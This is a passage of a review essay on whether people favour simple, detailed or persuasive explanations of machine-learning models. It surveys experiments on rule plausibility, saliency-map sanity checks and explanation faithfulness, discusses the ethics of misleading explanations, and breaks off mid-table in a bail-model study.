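Fürnkranz and colleagues then tested plausibility directly in five experiments, collecting 2,958 judgements from 390 people on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower. The first experiment used 1,002 of these judgements and 158 pairs of rules that programs had learned from data. Each pair had a short rule and a long one that covered about the same number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its odour, and the long rule based on its broad gills, smooth stalk, single ring and brown spore print.

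Participants said which rule seemed more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The researchers chose topics that people would understand without being able to tell which rules were true, so participants had to go by what sounded convincing. In the table below, a positive correlation means that people tended to prefer longer rules, and a negative one shorter rules.

| Topic | Pairs | Judgements | Correlation between length and plausibility |
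|---|---|---|---|
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |

The first two correlations are statistically significant and the last two are not. People did not show a preference for shorter rules on any topic.

The evidence that people prefer longer rules is weaker than the significance tests suggest. The largest correlation comes from only ten pairs of mushroom rules, with 25 judgements of each, and the analysis treated every judgement as independent. One or two odd pairs could have produced much of the effect. The participants were also not experts in any of the topics. The experiment is better evidence that people have no strong general preference for short rules than that they prefer long ones.

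### Why a longer rule might convince

One proposed reason is the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated in 1983. People read about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then said whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

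$$\Pr(F \wedge B \mid L) \le \Pr(B \mid L)$$

Here *B* means that Linda is a bank teller, *F* means that she is active in the feminist movement, and *L* is the description of her. Adding *F* makes the second answer resemble Linda more closely, and people mistake resemblance for probability. Extra conditions might make a rule more convincing in the same way.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because adding a detail to a claim about Linda makes it less likely to be true, while adding a condition to a rule without exceptions can't make the rule false. If all mushrooms with a certain odour are edible, then so are all mushrooms with that odour and a brown spore print. A person who thinks the long rule is more likely to be true is not committing a fallacy if that rule only adds conditions to the short one.

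Another possible reason is that people misread "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" usually includes anyone who is either. Someone who read a rule this way would think each added condition made it cover more cases.

To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with the mushroom and city rules, but added entry questions in which one rule's conditions excluded each other and participants had to prefer the other rule. Among those who passed, the correlation fell from 0.20 to −0.03 for city rules, but only from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushroom rules. Misreading "and" may therefore explain all of the preference found with the city rules, but not all of it with the mushroom rules. However, the new questions also raised the share of people who failed the entry quiz, from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so those who remained may simply have been more careful.

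People also pay too little attention to sample size. In the third experiment, participants saw how many films each rule covered and what percentage it got right. One rule classed English-language films as bad and was right about 518 of 995 (52%). A longer rule covered only English-language films from 2010 and was right about 29 of 55 (53%). With so few films, the longer rule's percentage has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so its lead of less than one point could easily be chance. Across the film rules, people's preferences correlated with the percentage (0.24) but not significantly with the number of films (−0.08). Neglecting sample size would therefore favour longer rules, which tend to have higher percentages and cover fewer cases because they can fit the data more closely.

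The fourth experiment is the most relevant to Herman's claim. Other participants rated how relevant individual conditions seemed, and the researchers compared these ratings with the earlier choices. For city rules, a rule's plausibility correlated with the relevance of its most relevant condition (0.31). One condition that seems important may be enough to make a rule convincing, and a longer rule is more likely to include one. This suggests that people find a rule more convincing when it matches their idea of what matters, although the researchers did not find the effect for traffic accidents. The fifth experiment tested whether people prefer rules with well-known conditions and found no significant effect.

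A rule can become more convincing without becoming less accurate. Earlier work by members of the same team suggested that people trust a rule more when its conditions belong together. A city that is a European capital of culture and has many book publishers sounds like a good place to live. Pairing that title with many new airlines is less persuasive. The team modified a rule-learning program to prefer related conditions, and its accuracy did not fall significantly. This works when many possible conditions divide the cases almost identically, so the program can choose the one that sounds best.

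All of these rules predicted facts about the world rather than the behavior of another model. The experiments therefore show what people find plausible, but not whether they would choose an unfaithful explanation over a faithful one.

### Do people follow a simple model more closely?

If simplicity is persuasive, people should follow a simple model more closely than a complicated one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices in New York with a model's help. One version of the model used two features of an apartment, and the other used eight. Some participants saw how the model calculated its price, while others saw only the result. The two-feature version was:

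$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

After rounding, both versions gave the same price for every ordinary apartment in the test, so any difference in how people behaved had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. At the end, they saw an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1,516,000, which was $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who noticed the problem could show it by giving a much lower estimate.

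The table gives the difference between groups divided by its standard error. Values below about 2 could easily be due to chance. The second experiment repeated the first with prices a tenth as high. In the third, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model.

| Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's price: advantage of the visible two-feature model over the other three versions | 12.1 | 10.4 | not tested |
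| Following the model: difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Correcting the three-bathroom price: disadvantage of visible models | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

Showing people a two-feature model made it much easier for them to predict its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Doing so would have helped them, because on ordinary apartments people with a model's help were more accurate than people without it but less accurate than the model itself.

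In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Simplicity had not changed how closely they followed the model, but a researcher who had collected only confidence ratings might have concluded that it was persuasive. In the second experiment, even the ratings did not differ significantly.

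Surprisingly, people corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment less when they could see how the model worked. The published analysis of variance for the first experiment implies a modest difference, about $37,000 on a price of about $1.5 million. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment, and that guessing the model's price had fixed a high figure in their minds.

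The fourth experiment tested the first of these ideas. It left out the guessing step, used only the two-feature model, and warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the model's workings again stayed closer to its excessive prices than people who did not, by 3.7 and 3.5 standard errors for two odd apartments. With the warning, the differences were 0.0 and 1.6 standard errors. Even a short and perfectly faithful explanation can therefore make people less likely to notice an error, at least when they aren't warned that the case is unusual.

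Showing participants all eight facts about each apartment may have made the two-feature model less persuasive. They knew that this model ignored six of the facts and may have thought it crude. The researchers did not tell them that adding those six facts barely improved accuracy.

### Which kinds of complexity get in the way?

Two further studies from another team separated several kinds of complexity. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) wrote lists of rules about imaginary aliens' food or medicine, so that participants couldn't rely on their own beliefs. Participants saw an alien's circumstances, a list of rules and a recommendation, and checked whether the recommendation followed from the rules. A footnote citing Herman excludes explanations meant to persuade, so this work concerns comprehensibility.

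The researchers recruited 600 people and analyzed data from 452, excluding most of the others for failing practice questions. Each extra line in a list added 3.8 seconds to the checking time for food and 3.3 seconds for medicine, and lowered satisfaction by 0.17 and 0.19 points, respectively, on a ten-point scale. At those rates, a ten-line list would take nearly half a minute longer to check than a two-line list and score about 1.4 points lower.

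Other kinds of complexity slowed people by different amounts. Some rules defined a new concept, such as "windy", which could mean that the alien was coughing or checking the news. Each new concept added 8.4 seconds for food and 4.6 for medicine, while repeating a term added only about 2 seconds.

Accuracy changed much less. After correction for the number of tests, only two effects on accuracy were significant, both for medicine. Longer lists reduced it, while more new concepts increased it. Narayanan and colleagues suggested that some difficult material may make people think more slowly and carefully.

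In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) added two tasks to the study: predicting the recommendation, and deciding whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change the answer. They recruited 900 people and kept 367. New concepts again slowed people the most, adding about 6 seconds each, while an extra line added about 1 second. Repeated terms had no significant effect on time, and no kind of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The task affected accuracy more, with people making more mistakes about changed circumstances than when predicting a recommendation.

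In both studies, people were roughly 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept wherever it was needed than when a separate line defined it. The researchers had expected the opposite, and Fürnkranz and colleagues had also argued that named concepts should help. Their example was a set of rules for telling whether an odd or even number of five facts are true, which shrinks from 16 rules to 8 if it defines intermediate concepts. The alien rules in the 2019 study used each defined concept only twice, so defining it separately saved little reading. A definition also adds a line while shortening the lines that use it, so whether the rules become simpler depends on whether a program counts lines or words.

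These studies come closest to supporting the claim that Gilpin and colleagues attributed to Herman, because people gave better ratings to explanations that took less time. But the 2019 questionnaire asked how easy an explanation was to use, and people can find one easy to use without finding it convincing. Lage and colleagues also pointed out that crowd workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, which may have affected their ratings. They suggested testing whether people still prefer the same explanations when they have no task to complete.

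### One cause or two?

*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007), a psychology paper, defined the simpler explanation as the one with fewer causes. In its first experiment, students read about an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused one. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% chose the single disease.

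The choice of the single disease may have had little to do with simplicity. If each disease independently affects one alien in ten, 10% of aliens have the single disease and only 1% have both of the others. In the same group, 39% of students justified their choice by saying that one disease was more likely, 39% said that it was enough to account for both symptoms, and only 17% appealed to simplicity itself.

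In later experiments, Lombrozo therefore told people how common the diseases were. They still needed disproportionate evidence before they preferred an explanation with two diseases to an explanation with one. Those who committed to a simple but unlikely explanation also tended to overestimate how common its cause was. So simplicity affected people's beliefs more than the frequencies justified, but people could overcome this preference when the probabilities made it clear that the complex explanation was more likely.

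More recent research has found conditions in which people prefer complexity. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, point out that simple explanations are often more probable before anyone looks at the evidence, but complex ones often account for the evidence better. Bayes' rule combines these considerations:

$$\Pr(E \mid D) \propto \Pr(E) \times \Pr(D \mid E)$$

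Suppose one disease affects 5% of patients and produces both of a patient's symptoms in 20% of cases. The probability of having this disease and both symptoms is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Two other diseases each affect 20% of patients independently, so 4% have both, and together they produce both symptoms in 90% of cases. The probability of having these two diseases and both symptoms is 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036. The two-disease explanation is therefore more than three times as likely, and preferring it to the simpler one is good reasoning.

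In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They preferred the simple one most strongly when choosing between one cause and two to explain two independent effects. The preference was modest when the choice was between one cause and two that jointly produced a single effect, and in another arrangement people preferred the complex explanation.

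The answer also depends on the definition of simplicity. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* lists formal definitions based on measures such as the length of a computer program or the number of parameters in a model. Psychologists sometimes count only the causes that an explanation leaves unexplained. If a burst pipe floods a cellar and ruins a boiler, the explanation involves several events but only one unexplained cause, the burst pipe.

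These experiments apply only loosely to explanations of machine learning models. A rule with two conditions differs from a story with two causes, and a person asking why an alien is ill wants to know what happened, not how a program makes its predictions. But the experiments do show that a preference for simplicity depends on the alternatives and on what people know about them, so human evaluations are unlikely to all have a fixed bias toward simplicity.

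### Detail can persuade too

The warning about simplicity is most convincing for tests of how easy an explanation is to use, especially if participants want to finish quickly, and much less convincing for tests of which explanation people believe. Herman's version, that people reward explanations that match their expectations, whatever the length, better fits the results on how plausible people find rules. Testing it still requires an experiment that also measures how faithful the explanations are to the model, because a condition that seems relevant to people may also be one that the model uses.

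Which version is right affects what a developer should do. If people are drawn to explanations that are too simple, offering more detail should help, as Gilpin and colleagues recommended. But detail can also make people trust a system more than they should. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of systems that advise clinicians, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short or missing explanations prevented overreliance but lowered trust.

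A bank that wanted to reassure the loan officer could therefore add long employment to its rule about income and home ownership. The rule would look more thorough but wouldn't match the model any better. An evaluation that guarded only against oversimplified explanations would rate this longer rule above the shorter one about income and debt, even though the shorter one matches the model more closely.

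## Can an explanation look right without reflecting the model?

Researchers need a way to check accuracy without relying on anyone's opinion before they can show that people reward agreeable explanations over accurate ones. Such a check was possible early on for saliency maps. A map that explains a particular network should change when the network changes, and researchers can test this without knowing what the correct map looks like.

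Researchers also had reason to distrust saliency maps, because they had often chosen between methods by eye. The simplest map, the gradient, shows how much a small change to each pixel would change the network's score for a class, and it usually looks like noise. Later methods gave cleaner pictures. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the maps for many noisy copies of the input. Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that the SmoothGrad paper, like earlier work, judged maps only qualitatively, on the grounds that nobody knew what the correct map was.

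### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the most popular saliency methods in two ways. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drew a new map at each stage. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 stages, after which the network retained nothing from its training.

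In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7. They trained networks until the networks matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which is possible only by memorising them. On new pictures the networks did no better than guessing. They ran this test only on small pictures of digits and clothing. The paper explains the test's purpose with a medical example. If a map stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

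| Method | How it makes a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the effect of each pixel on the class score | Passed |
| GradCAM | Weights the patterns found by the last convolutional layer by their effect on the class score | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | Computes the gradient but discards negative values at each layer | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the two previous maps together | Failed |
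| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank picture and the real one, then multiplies by the pixel values | Picture survived, signs did not |

For integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of scrambling the model's weights. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were soon unrelated to the original ones. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 9 and 8, and their gradients are 2, −1, 1 and −3. The products are 0, 0, 9 and −24. If the gradients are replaced with the random values −1, 3, −2 and 1, the products are 0, 0, −18 and 8. Both maps show the object because they leave the dark pixels blank and mark the bright ones, but the signs of the bright pixels are reversed. Many displays drop the signs, which leaves users little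 chance of noticing the difference.

These tests are easy to pass. A program that turned a network's weights into a pattern of random dots would pass both, since different weights would give different dots. The tests also had no human participants. Adebayo and colleagues based their descriptions of how the maps look on their own inspection and on computed measures of similarity, which sometimes conflicted.

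### Why Guided Backprop redraws the picture

An edge detector is a standard program that draws lines where the brightness of a picture changes sharply. It uses no neural network or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Given a photograph of a bird, it draws the bird's outline. Anyone who expects a classifier to recognise birds by their shape could easily accept that outline as an explanation of the classifier's decision, a risk the researchers called confirmation bias.

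Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why Guided Backprop behaves in this way. Take a simple network with random weights and a small patch *y* of the picture. Each of the network's *N* filters *w<sub>i</sub>* responds to the patch only if *w<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*y* is positive, and a weight *V<sub>i</sub>* connects its response to the class score. Up to a scaling factor, the map at that patch is:

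$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_i)\,w_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i^\top y>0]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[h(V)]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[w\,\mathbf{1}[w^\top y>0]\bigr]$$

The second factor on the right is an average over the filters that respond to the patch. These all resemble the patch slightly, and their other features cancel out, so their average is a faint copy of the patch. The first factor determines whether this copy appears in the map. For the plain gradient, *h(V)* is *V*, whose positive and negative values average to zero, so only noise is left. Guided Backprop discards the negative values, so the average of *h(V)* is positive and the copy appears. With enough filters, the map approximates the whole input picture, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

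A network doesn't need many filters to produce a copy of the picture, because each filter covers only a small patch. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a network with 64 local filters gave a clearer copy than one with 70,000 units each connected to the whole picture.

The proof covers only networks with random weights. In a trained network, the filters respond to only some kinds of patch, so Guided Backprop redraws only part of the picture, often without the background. To test whether this partial copy depended on the predicted class, the researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that a trained network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backprop map barely changed.

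These results also qualify the claim by Adebayo and colleagues that some methods are independent of what the network has learned. Nie and colleagues found that training the convolutional layers, which contain the filters, removed the background from Guided Backprop's maps. Training the later layers, which combine the filters' responses into a decision, made almost no difference.

### Were the test pictures too simple?

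Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a good method might fail the first test because of the pictures used. A correct map for a trained network should highlight a handwritten digit, but a map for a random network may well highlight it too, because the digit is the only thing in the picture. The two maps would then match even if the method were good. Photographs with one centred object could have the same problem.

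They proposed averaging the difference between the maps over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \bigl(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\bigr)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here *S(x; M<sub>t</sub>)* is the map of picture *x* for a network trained on task *t*, and *M′* is an untrained network of the same design. The last factor is the probability of each task given the picture. The original test corresponds to using only ordinary tasks, such as naming the digit.

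Yona and Greenfeld then invented tasks for which a trained and an untrained network should give different maps. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, they put two photographs side by side and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of five classes. When the photographs showed an espresso and a baboon, Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both halves for an untrained one. On these tasks, it did as well as the plain gradient.

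So the first test can't establish that Guided Backprop never reflects the network. Nie and colleagues' account may explain the new results, since training can make the filters stop responding to an irrelevant object. But the reply covers only two methods and doesn't address the shuffled-label test. It also relies largely on looking at example maps, although here the researchers had designed the tasks and knew what to look for.

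Yona and Greenfeld accepted that nobody should explain a model with a map that is independent of it. They concluded that the test, done properly, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Their objection also doesn't help someone looking at an ordinary photograph. If trained and untrained networks produce nearly the same map of a bird, for whatever reason, the viewer can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything.

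### Randomised networks since then

Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new kind of image classifier and found that the maps changed substantially.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features. A language model described each feature, for example by the kind of text that activates it, and then used the description to identify where the feature was active. The description's score was its success rate at this task. In many settings, features from models with random weights scored about as well as features from trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models.

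This failure differs from Guided Backprop's. Many features of the random models responded to only one word or word fragment, so a description could report this accurately and still reveal nothing the model had learned. Because the judge was also a language model, the result concerns automated scores rather than human preferences.

Replacing visual inspection with a formula has its own problems. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, also treats visual inspection as insufficient, but reports that the results of tests that alter the highlighted regions depend on the size of those regions and on what replaces them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that two accepted measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

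### Can people see what a network used?

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people could read saliency maps correctly. They collected photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. In one version every caption named the object, and in others some or all of the captions were random words. A network trained on these pictures could use the photograph, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers removed the captions and measured how far accuracy fell. For cabs, every network relied mainly on the photograph.

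They then showed maps to 50 workers on Mechanical Turk, using two networks and two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. For each class and method, a worker saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the photograph and the caption had been to the network. Workers reached the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For one of the cab networks, workers thought the caption had mattered more.

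Each worker did six tasks, for a total of 300 judgements. If these were independent, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, so the maps may have helped a little or not at all. The experiment also doesn't show whether the maps were wrong or the workers misread them, because the researchers checked what the networks used but not whether each map showed it. Kim and colleagues were proposing an alternative that scores how much a network relies on a concept the user chooses. Those scores closely matched what the networks had used, but no workers tried to interpret them, so the two methods weren't tested in the same way.

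### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

A separate team at Princeton ran a much larger set of experiments for *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), recruiting 950 people for 19 studies of four visual explanation methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the picture to examples from the training data. In one task, participants saw a picture and an explanation of the model's prediction, but not the predicted class's name, and judged whether the prediction was correct.

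| Explanation | Pictures | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM | Various objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | Various objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, participants accepted 60% of the wrong predictions, compared with 71% of the correct ones. The researchers attributed this to confirmation bias, but some participants may simply have tended to answer "correct". The study had no group without explanations to check for this, because those participants would have had nothing to base their answers on.

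A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction shows how the model went wrong, and it may still look reasonable, so these results are not evidence that people like unfaithful explanations. GradCAM had passed both of the 2018 tests, yet its explanations of wrong bird predictions were the ones people accepted most often.

In another task from the same paper, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one. With GradCAM and the bird pictures, they did so 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. When they were asked instead which class the model had chosen, they identified it in 53.6% of the cases where the model was wrong. The heatmaps therefore conveyed something about the model, even where they didn't help participants spot its mistakes.

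BagNet's heatmaps are faithful by design because the model sums each class's heatmap and predicts the class with the highest total. Participants only had to find the strongest of four heatmaps. When BagNet was wrong about a bird, they did so 30.0% of the time, which suggests that people can also misread a faithful explanation.

Newer studies have found mixed results on how well people spot a model's wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more of a language model's answers when they saw its reasoning or an explanation, and some kinds of explanation led them to accept many wrong ones. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports a small study of a system that answers questions about documents. Participants could reliably tell correct predictions from wrong ones,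 although some of the heatmaps looked plausible while marking irrelevant regions.

### Heatmaps that differ only in accuracy

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test. Earlier experiments had mostly compared different explanation methods, whose heatmaps differ in sharpness and complexity as well as accuracy. Baer and colleagues kept the heatmaps' appearance the same and varied only their accuracy. They generated wavy lines, each with a peak or a valley hidden at a random place, and told 200 participants that an AI sorted the lines into two classes. There was no real AI, and a line's class depended only on whether it contained a peak or a valley, so the researchers knew exactly where a correct heatmap should point.

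The researchers divided participants into four groups. One saw heatmaps centred on the hidden feature. For the other three, the researchers moved the highlighted region sideways so that it overlapped the feature by 85%, 70% or 55%. The colours and smoothness stayed the same, and since the lines were abstract, participants had no recognizable object, such as a bird, to check the heatmap against.

Among participants shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although their accuracy at predicting its classifications was close to guessing. These ratings fell as the heatmaps got worse, but they were a poor guide to who had understood. Among participants with correct heatmaps, higher ratings went with somewhat better predictions (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question). In the other groups, the correlations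 were mostly close to zero.

The experiment shows that people can feel they understand an explanation even when nearly half of the region it highlights is in the wrong place. It doesn't show that they prefer such explanations, because each participant saw only one level of accuracy, and the more accurate heatmaps tended to get better ratings. Two other studies suggest that faithful explanations can help people predict a model's behavior. In the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), maps computed without the model made people worse at predicting it than no explanation did. In a 33-person pilot for *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), people predicted a bird classifier's behavior best with explanations designed to be more faithful.

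The evidence from saliency maps therefore supports a weaker claim than Herman's. Appearance can fail as a guide to faithfulness, so choosing methods by eye is risky, but her argument also requires people to favour the less faithful explanation when they have a choice. Researchers still ask people to make such choices without settling whether they do. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 computer vision students compared gradient maps from three versions of a classifier, and 58% found the smoothest version's maps the most comprehensible. One student praised them because each "better matches the object". But the three versions were trained differently, so the neater maps might accurately show a network that relies more on the object, and we can't tell from the students' ratings whether they do.

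## Is it wrong to give people a persuasive explanation?

Herman left open whether persuasive explanations are wrong. She asked "When is it unethical to manipulate an explanation to better persuade users?" and how researchers should balance transparency and ethics against the wish for interpretability, but she answered neither question. The first is hard to answer because her definitions count pruning a decision tree so that a nurse can follow it as persuasion, and hardly anyone would object to that. She also classed trust and understanding, two of her three ethical reasons for wanting explanations, as persuasive goals, so the conflict is partly between one ethical goal and another. For example, a hospital that simplifies an explanation for its patients gives up some transparency to help them understand.

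### Gilpin and colleagues' answer

Gilpin and colleagues repeated both questions, then called it "fundamentally unethical" to win people's trust in a complex system with a simplified description whose limitations they can't understand. They thought it even worse to optimise an explanation so that it hides the system's undesirable attributes. Such explanations are inherently misleading, they argued, and may lead a user to "justifiably" reach dangerous or unfounded conclusions. If a user reasons sensibly from what she was told, the blame for the result lies with whoever supplied the explanation.

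This rules out a persuasive description only if it is simplified, is meant to increase trust, and has limits that users cannot understand. The table applies these conditions to the bank whose model approves people who have either high income and low debt or a home and long employment.

| What the bank does | Does the claim condemn it? |
|---|---|
| Reassures customers with the rule about income and debt, when they can't tell that other people qualify too | Yes |
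| Reassures them with the same rule, but adds that there are other ways to qualify and customers understand this | No |
| Gives the rule without the addition, to help people decide whether to apply | No, because the aim isn't trust |
| Reassures customers with the full four-fact rule | No, because it leaves nothing out |
| Uses a model that also penalises older applicants, and reassures customers with a rule chosen to hide this | Yes, and more strongly |

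The third case is awkward for the condition about trust. Someone with a home and a long-held job would read the rule, conclude that the bank would refuse her, and not apply. She is misled just as badly as a customer whom the bank set out to reassure. If the objection to these explanations is that they mislead, the bank's purpose shouldn't matter. One possible defence of the condition is that a company gains from misplaced trust, as in Weller's cases where an explanation is given to the user but benefits the deployer. Gilpin and colleagues did not make that argument.

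It is also unclear what users would have to understand about an explanation's limitations. They might only need to know that it is approximate, which a line of small print could achieve, or they might need to know where it fails. Developers of a large neural network may not know that themselves, so the stricter reading would rule out nearly every simplified explanation intended to build trust.

The same paper also presents building trust as a goal of explanation. Its introduction calls for models that can summarise the reasons for a network's behaviour, "gain the trust of users", or produce insights about the causes of decisions. It later describes explanations that are "admittedly non-representative" of how the system decides, but offer some justification to build trust in the system's accuracy and reasonableness. It lists these alongside other methods without mentioning its earlier ethical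 claim.

The two positions are compatible if trust is meant to come from accurate explanations, and the introduction does call for systems that people can question and audit. But researchers who admit that an explanation is unrepresentative usually do so in a paper, which the people whose trust they hope to gain may not read.

### Simplifying in science

Scientists often simplify without being accused of deceit. A physics teacher who ignores friction says something false about every real slope, but it helps her students learn. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a philosophical case for treating explanations of machine learning models the same way. A completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as opaque as the model, while a simpler one must contain some falsehood. Oh argues that the simpler explanation can still provide understanding, because understanding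 does not require every part of an explanation to be true.

Oh's conditions are that researchers acknowledge where the explanation departs from the truth, state the range of cases it covers, and test what it predicts. The main example is a 2024 study by Klein and colleagues, who trained a model to recognise type 2 diabetes from pictures of pancreatic tissue. Explanations of the model drew their attention to fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. They then measured the distances themselves and, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

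In this study, the researchers used the explanation to generate hypotheses about the pancreas. It didn't have to describe the model correctly, because they could check the hypotheses against the tissue. Suppose a model diagnoses 90 out of 100 patients correctly, and an explanation model gives a different diagnosis for only the other 10. If those 10 diagnoses are correct, the explanation model is right about every patient but misdescribes the original model in a tenth of cases. A scientist might be delighted with it, but a patient who wants to know why the original model misdiagnosed her would learn nothing from it, and neither would a borrower who was wrongly refused a loan in a similar case.

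Oh limits the argument to scientific uses of models that researchers can freely inspect, and leaves ethical obligations aside. Even so, it is a good reply to anyone who thinks every loss of faithfulness is dishonest. It answers Gilpin and colleagues less well, because they objected to simplifications only when users cannot understand the limits. Oh's requirement that researchers acknowledge those limits is similar, but the two conditions differ in who has to understand them. Klein and colleagues were experts using their own explanation, unlike a bank's customers.

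### Real evidence, wrong impression

An explanation can also mislead without simplifying very much. In *Grounded but Misleading*, An, Ng and colleagues (2026) were concerned about explanations that cite real evidence but give the wrong idea of what it means. They started with 18 messages that a scam detector had correctly flagged, and identified the words that had most influenced the detector. A language model then wrote explanations, some of which cited these words. The explanations treated half of the messages as dangerous and played down the danger of the other half.

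An and colleagues asked 28 people to rate explanations from 1 to 5. Among the explanations that cited the detector's evidence, those that played down the danger scored 1.41 points lower for helpfulness and 1.08 points lower for appropriateness. Their score for referring to specific cues in the message was only 0.39 points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers call this a grounding illusion: an explanation still looks well supported even when its interpretation is wrong.

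"Illusion" seems too strong a word for these results. Participants rated whether the explanation referred to specific cues, and it did, so a high score was correct. For helpfulness, they rated how well the explanation showed why the message was risky, so they learned from the question that it was risky. Nobody asked them whether they would have trusted the message. The reassuring and alarming explanations were also about different messages, which may account for some of the differences.

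The reassuring explanations also weren't fully faithful. They were right about which words mattered to the detector but wrong about what it treated those words as evidence of. Still, the study shows that checking whether an explanation cites real evidence isn't enough, because explanations that people found much less helpful would have passed that check.

### Law students and a biased bail model

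Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied the case that Gilpin and colleagues had considered worst, an explanation designed to hide something undesirable. They used the example of bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant may go home before trial. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use and which it should leave out. The students most clearly wanted it to leave out race and gender, and most wanted it to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

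The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. The model was a readable set of rules, so they could show it to some students directly. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
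|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
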